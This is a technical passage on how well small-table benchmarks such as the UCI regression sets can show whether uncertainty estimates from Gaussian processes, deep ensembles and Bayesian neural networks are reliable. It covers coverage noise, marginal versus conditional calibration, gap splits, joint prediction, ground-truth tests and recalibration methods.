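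If each PFN copy had learned the exact Bayesian prediction under its prior, all the copies would agree and averaging them would change nothing. The gain from averaging is therefore evidence that single PFNs still fall short of that prediction. The copies also disagree for a different reason than the members of an ordinary deep ensemble do. Their disagreement reflects imperfect pretraining, while each copy's prediction already includes the uncertainty from having few rows.

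## What can scores on small tables show about reliable uncertainty?

Scores on small tables can reveal that a method's error bars are badly wrong near its training data. They are much weaker evidence that the error bars are right for a particular row, or for an input unlike any in the table. Each test set has too few rows to measure coverage precisely, errors in different groups of rows can cancel out, and random splits contain few unfamiliar inputs. Tests designed to address these problems have not produced a clear winner between GPs and deep ensembles. Which method ranks higher depends on how the test inputs differ from the training data and on which score the researchers use.

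### Thirty-one test rows

A Yacht split has 31 test rows. Even if a method's 95% intervals are exactly right, the share of targets inside them varies by chance, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95\times0.05/31}\approx0.039$, or about 4 percentage points. Such intervals contain all 31 targets in about one split in five. If a method's intervals really cover only 85% of targets, they still contain at least 29 of the 31 (about 94%) in about one split in seven.

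A test set needs about 185 rows to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a true coverage of 90% and one of 95%. The five smallest regression tables have between 31 and 160 test rows per split.

Averaging over 20 random splits reduces noise less than averaging over independent test sets would, because the splits reuse rows. On Yacht, they produce 620 test results from only 308 rows. Each row is tested about twice on average, and about 37 rows are never tested. If all 620 results came from different rows, the standard error of the coverage would be 0.9 points. But a row with an unusual target probably falls outside its interval in every split that tests it. If this always happened, the standard error would be about 1.5 points. Ten-fold cross-validation, which tests every row exactly once, would lower it to 1.2 points with half as many training runs.

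The training sets overlap even more, since any two of them share about 90% of their rows. The standard errors in published tables therefore mostly measure how much a score depends on the choice of split. Running 2,000 splits instead of 20 would make the standard errors ten times smaller without adding any hulls to the data, so they are a poor guide to how a method would do on a new sample from the same source.

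Counting wins across tables also gives little evidence about which method is better. If each of the eight tables were a coin toss between two equally good methods, one of them would lead by at least five to three 73% of the time. The 2026 ensemble led the NNGP on NLL by five to three. A lead of at least seven to one would still happen by chance 7% of the time.

### Right on average, wrong for every group

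Suppose a table has equal numbers of new and old houses, and a model's price errors have a standard deviation of $1,000 for new houses and $3,000 for old ones. The model gives every house an 80% interval of its predicted price plus or minus $2,580. That interval contains 99% of the new houses' prices and 61% of the old houses' prices, so overall coverage is the stated 80% even though coverage is wrong for both groups.

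The average width of the intervals doesn't reveal the problem. The right half-widths would be 1.28 and 3.84, which average 2.56.

In this example the intervals have marginal calibration, which is correct coverage over the whole population. Someone buying an old house needs conditional calibration, which is correct coverage among houses like that one. Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, distinguish two versions that a test can check. Write $F_X$ for the cumulative distribution that the model predicts at input $X$, and $f$ for the density of a particular forecast $F$. Then

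$$\text{quantile calibration:}\quad P\big(Y \le F_X^{-1}(p)\big) = p \ \text{ for every } p,$$

$$\text{distribution calibration:}\quad P(Y=y \mid F_X = F) = f(y) \ \text{ for every } y \text{ and } F.$$

Quantile calibration only has to hold on average over all rows. Distribution calibration is stronger, because it requires the targets to follow the forecast among all rows that share that forecast. But it doesn't require the forecast to be right for each kind of house. If new and old houses had the same range of predicted prices, a model could satisfy both definitions by giving every house the mixture of the two error distributions. Its intervals would then be too wide for new houses and too narrow for old ones.

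This failure does raise NLL. In the example, the best single Gaussian spread gives an average NLL of 2.22, while the two correct spreads give 1.97. But a 29% higher RMSE would raise NLL by the same amount, so a worse NLL alone doesn't show whether the problem is in the predictions or the error bars.

Given enough rows, checking coverage separately for each group would reveal differences between groups. But dividing the 51 test rows of a Boston split into four groups leaves about 13 in each, so a coverage estimate of 80% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

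### What NLL measures on a noisy table

Most of the error on a noisy table comes from the noise, so NLL mainly measures how well a method estimates the noise. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the epistemic variance at a typical test row is 0.05. A model that gets the noise right but includes no epistemic variance has an expected NLL only 0.0006 above the best possible. If a model has the correct epistemic variance but overestimates the noise standard deviation by 20%, its expected NLL is 0.027 above the best possible, an excess about 45 times as large. Standard errors on the benchmark are rarely below 0.01, so the 0.0006 difference from missing epistemic uncertainty cannot be detected.

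Missing the epistemic uncertainty on rare, unfamiliar rows raises the average NLL only slightly. If one test row in 100 lies so far from the training data that its epistemic variance should be 9, and the model reports none, that row's NLL is about 3.3 too high on average. This adds 0.033 to the average over the whole test set, about as much as the 20% mistake in the noise, even though the model's standard deviation on that row is less than a third of the right size. Almost three quarters of Yacht test sets would contain no such row.

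NLL is more informative about epistemic uncertainty when a table has little noise, as Naval and Energy do. Even on these tables, random splits test that uncertainty only near the training rows.

### Removing the middle of the data

A random split draws its test rows from the same population as its training rows, so most test rows have close neighbours in the training set. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, made harder splits from the same UCI tables. They sorted the rows by one input column, held out the middle third for testing and used the outer two thirds for training and validation. They repeated this for every input column, so a table with eight inputs has eight "gap splits".

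Scores on the standard splits did not reveal a serious failure of mean-field variational inference, which approximates a BNN's posterior by giving each weight an independent Gaussian. It was among the best methods on those splits, but on the gap splits of Energy and Naval it did about as badly as a single network with no epistemic uncertainty. That network's log-likelihood was dozens or hundreds of units worse than that of the linearised Laplace approximation. For a Gaussian prediction, a loss of 100 units corresponds to an error of about 14 predicted standard deviations. The single network was competitive even on the gap splits of Power, Protein and Wine.

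Foong and colleagues prove part of the reason for a simplified BNN with one hidden ReLU layer, fixed input weights and independent output weights. Its output variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \mathrm{Var}[b] + \sum_j \mathrm{Var}[W_j]\,\phi(z_j(x))^2.$$

The variance is a sum of squared ReLUs, each a convex function of the input, so it is convex too. Halfway between two clusters of training data, it therefore cannot exceed the average of its values at the clusters. Wider error bars in the gap require correlated weights, so that a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another where there are data. When the researchers kept the input weights fixed but allowed the output weights to be correlated, the error bars widened between the clusters.

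Linearised Laplace keeps those correlations and was the only method that did well on the standard splits without failing badly on any gap split. It amounts to a GP with a trained network's tangent kernel, like the linearised networks of Immer and colleagues. Foong and colleagues did not test infinite-width GPs or deep ensembles.

GPs don't have the convexity problem, but their error bars in a gap depend on the kernel. For example, with observations at $-2$ and $2$, a noise variance of 0.1, and a squared exponential kernel with a length-scale of 1, the variance of the function is 0.09 at either observation and 0.97 midway between them. With a length-scale of 4, it is 0.087 in all three places. The modeller has to infer the length-scale from rows outside the gap, and if the function varies faster inside the gap, the error bars there will be too narrow.

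A gap in a column's values is also a fair test only if that column helps predict the target. Otherwise, as *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression Using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (2020) points out, no model needs to be less certain in the gap. The paper therefore uses only columns that correlate strongly with the target, such as the number of rooms in Boston and the amount of cement in Concrete. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) reproduces the extreme result on Naval, reporting that single networks and variational inference again failed completely there because the training and test rows differ so much.

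### Predicting several rows together

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) use two coins in *The Neural Testbed* to show how ignoring the correlation between predictions can lead to worse decisions. One coin is known to be fair. The other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. Over two tosses, the fair coin has a 25% chance of each of the four outcomes, while the other has a 50% chance of two heads and a 50% chance of two tails. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should toss the unknown coin first, keep tossing it if it lands heads, and otherwise switch to the fair one. Nobody could work out this strategy from the single-toss probabilities alone, because they are the same for both coins.

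They then generated many two-class classification problems with two input features, using random ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better) from the truth to each method's predictions, for one test input and for ten test inputs jointly.

| Method | One input | Ten inputs together |
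|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| BNN sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its joint loss should be about ten times its loss on one input. The deep ensemble's joint loss was hardly better than the single network's, so the disagreement among its members contained almost no useful information about which labels go together. Adding a fixed random function to each member, much as He and colleagues do, cut the joint loss by a quarter without changing the loss on single inputs.

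On a bandit problem, a decision-making task, performance correlated strongly with the joint score but not significantly with the single-input score. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) found that, on the same testbed, a single network with a small added component made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks.

The testbed favours methods that approximate Bayesian inference, because random networks of the same kind generated the data. It also has only two input columns, and Osband and colleagues did not test a GP. An exact GP gives the covariance between any two predictions in closed form, but the accuracy of that covariance depends on the kernel. *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* (Wang, 2020) proposes measuring this accuracy directly for both BNNs and GPs, by correlating a model's estimated correlations with the true ones.

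### Tables with a known truth

Real tables never reveal the correct epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoid this by keeping the inputs of 13 real UCI and OpenML tables and generating new targets. They draw a function from a known prior (a GP, a sum of regression trees or a BNN), add noise of known variance, and compute or sample the posterior under that same prior. The correct epistemic uncertainty of a method that predicts $\hat a(x)$ is then

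$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)\mid \text{data}] + \big(\hat a(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid\text{data}]\big)^2.$$

The second term penalizes a method for its own poor predictions. An underfitted model can have very little spread and still be far from the best available prediction.

Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods under 312 combinations of table, prior, noise pattern and training coverage, with 10 repetitions each. On the test rows, the rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise variance. The two best methods on both measures were a variational GP and a network with a GP output layer and hidden layers constrained to keep distant inputs apart. Every method's estimate followed the posterior variance more closely than it followed the full expression above, so each estimate left out part of the method's own prediction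 error.

These scores depend only on the order of the error bars, so a method whose error bars were all ten times too small could still have a perfect rank correlation. GPs also had some advantage when a GP had generated the function, as other methods did with their own kind of prior. The best and worst methods were still the same under all three priors.

A second experiment shows why detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute for such tests. The researchers trained each method on white wines and asked whether its epistemic uncertainty was higher for red ones. The scores are AUCs, so random guessing would get 0.5. In the last column, the red and white wines are equally far from the training data.

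| Method | All test wines | Wines at matched distances |
|---|---|---|
| GP | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| Variational GP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Distance from the training data alone | 0.982 | 0.537 |

With all the wines included, the GPs did no better than a simple distance formula. At matched distances, the deep ensemble scored best because its members disagreed more about red wines with unusual combinations of features. But it still missed most of the available signal, since a classifier trained to separate the two colours scored 0.954. The variational GP hardly reacted to these red wines, though it had estimated the true epistemic uncertainty among white wines far better than the ensemble had.

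### Ensembles and GPs in physics

Physicists can also test error bars against a known answer. Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026), in *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, reconstructed a function that describes how up and down quarks differ in their shares of a proton's momentum. They chose the true function themselves and generated 248 noisy measurements from it. Their main score, the normalised bias, compares the error of the mean prediction with the covariance that the method claims. If $d$ is the vector of errors and $C$ is that covariance, restricted to its $m$ largest directions, then

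$$R_b = \sqrt{\frac{d^\top C^{-1} d}{m}}.$$

A value near 1 is right, and higher values mean overconfidence.

| Method | Normalised bias |
|---|---|
| GP, squared exponential kernel | 1.08 |
| Ensemble, all networks trained on the same noisy data | 2.84 |
| Ensemble, each network trained on its own noisier copy | 0.74 |
| Tangent kernel of a randomly initialised network | 9.5 |
| Tangent kernel of the trained network | 0.67 |

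The two ensembles agree well with the theory of wide networks. In that theory, members trained on the same noisy targets disagree too little near the data, and giving each member separate noise corrects this. The standard deep ensemble on the UCI tables also trains every member on the same targets, so its epistemic variance is too small. On a noisy table, the noise it predicts hides this shortfall in the total variance.

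The untrained tangent kernel's poor score comes from one finite network, so it doesn't show that the infinite-width NTK would also score poorly. The other scores are also imprecise. For the ensemble trained on separate copies, any score from 0.49 to 1.51 would be compatible with correct error bars, and the results come from a single simulated dataset. Elmer and colleagues conclude that the test can rule out gross overconfidence but cannot establish that error bars are right.

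Ignoring the correlations between predictions lowered the GP's normalised bias from 1.08 to 0.38, so its error bars looked far too wide when judged one point at a time.

Outside the range of the data, the error bars mostly reflected assumptions. All the main methods multiplied the function by a factor that forces it to zero at both ends. Changing the exponent in that factor from 1 to 0.5 made almost no difference where there were measurements but substantially changed both the prediction and the error bars beyond them. The GP's error bars shrank to zero at the ends by construction, and at the lower end they did not contain the true values.

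In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) used a formula from fluid dynamics with two inputs and three outputs. Their 80,000 training points were noise-free, so all the uncertainty was epistemic. An exact GP was the most accurate method (RMSE 0.00002), followed by an ensemble of 40 small networks (0.00046).

They then removed all the training points on each side of a boundary in turn and tested over the whole range.

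| Training region | RMSE, GP | RMSE, ensemble | Miscalibration, GP | Miscalibration, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First side | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.363 | 0.138 |
| Second side | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.289 | 0.116 |

The GP still had the smallest errors. The ensemble ranked second on one test and fourth of five on the other. But its error bars were better than the GP's, with lower miscalibration (the area between stated and observed coverage) and the best NLL of all the methods on both tests. Grogan and colleagues conclude that the ensemble was the best method overall for epistemic uncertainty.

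That doesn't make its error bars reliable. The paper defines its figures for average spread as standard deviations, but they fit the NLLs only if they are variances. If they are variances, the ensemble's typical error bar was at most about half its typical error, while the GP's was clearly too wide. The GP's uncertainty grew with distance from the training points, but the largest errors on the second test were not at the most distant points. The ensemble's uncertainty followed the errors better, though the ensemble was overconfident near the boundary. The experiment is also very different from Boston Housing because it has a huge number of noise-free rows.

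### The case for the benchmark

The UCI regression tables are still a sensible first test. They are public, and exact GPs and small ensembles take little computing time on most of them, so anyone can rerun a suspicious result. Mukhoti and colleagues reran dropout results and overturned several published rankings. A method that fails on rows close to its training data is unlikely to do better elsewhere. Some failures, such as the disagreement-only ensemble's on Boston, are large enough to reject a method without analysing standard errors.

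Osband and colleagues warn that researchers who keep adjusting their methods to the same shared datasets will eventually fit the peculiarities of those datasets. Generated problems avoid this because they supply unlimited fresh test data, but they may not resemble real tables. Wizgall and colleagues combine real inputs with generated targets, which is a good compromise, and running NNGPs and deep ensembles on such data alongside the usual splits would take little extra work. Where rows have dates, a split by time would also be easy to add and is useful because the ranking of He and colleagues' methods on Flight Delays changed as the data drifted.

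### Repairing error bars after training

If a model's error bars are all too narrow by the same factor, a scale factor fitted to a few held-out rows can correct them. With 31 rows and Gaussian errors, imprecision in the fitted factor adds about 0.016 to expected NLL. The coarse noise grid in the 2020 GP comparison could add up to 0.34, so the correction would have been well worth making.

Quantile recalibration is more flexible. If 90% of the held-out targets fall inside a model's 99% intervals, it relabels those intervals as 90% intervals. Kuleshov and Deshpande go further by training a small network to predict the target's distribution from nine quantiles of the original forecast, so the network can correct wide and narrow forecasts differently. They prove that with enough held-out data from the same population, this method gives distribution calibration without worsening a proper score.

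Small tables may not have enough data for recalibration. Kuleshov and Deshpande held out 15% of the training rows for it, which is about 35 rows on Yacht. They scored predicted quantiles with the check score (lower is better). Quantile recalibration made five-member ensembles worse on Boston (from 3.82 to 5.49) and Yacht (from 4.60 to 4.93). Kuleshov and Deshpande's own method improved both, to 3.62 and 4.27. However, the ensembles were poor even before recalibration. Their mean absolute error on Boston was 8.42, compared with 3.45 for Bayesian linear regression, so the results are weak evidence about recalibrating a good ensemble.

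Conformal prediction also works for regression. In its simplest form, it computes the absolute errors on $n$ held-out rows and uses one of the largest as the half-width of every new interval. For 90% coverage with 31 held-out rows, it uses the 29th smallest error. The average coverage is then at least $29/32$, or 91%, provided the new rows come from the same population. For one particular set of 31 rows, coverage typically differs from that by about 5 percentage points. A 99% interval needs at least 99 held-out rows; with fewer, it is infinitely wide.

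These constant-width intervals covered 99% of new houses and 61% of old ones. Dividing each error by the model's predicted standard deviation lets the widths vary, but this helps only if the model already assigns larger standard deviations to the rows with larger errors. Recalibration can correct the size of the error bars much more easily than their ranking across rows. It cannot separate noise from lack of data, and it cannot supply missing correlations between rows when it adjusts each prediction separately.

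Neither approach protects against a shift in the inputs. On a gap split, the held-out rows come from outside the gap, so the coverage guarantee does not extend to the test rows inside it. A correction learned from the held-out houses may also be wrong for the test houses.
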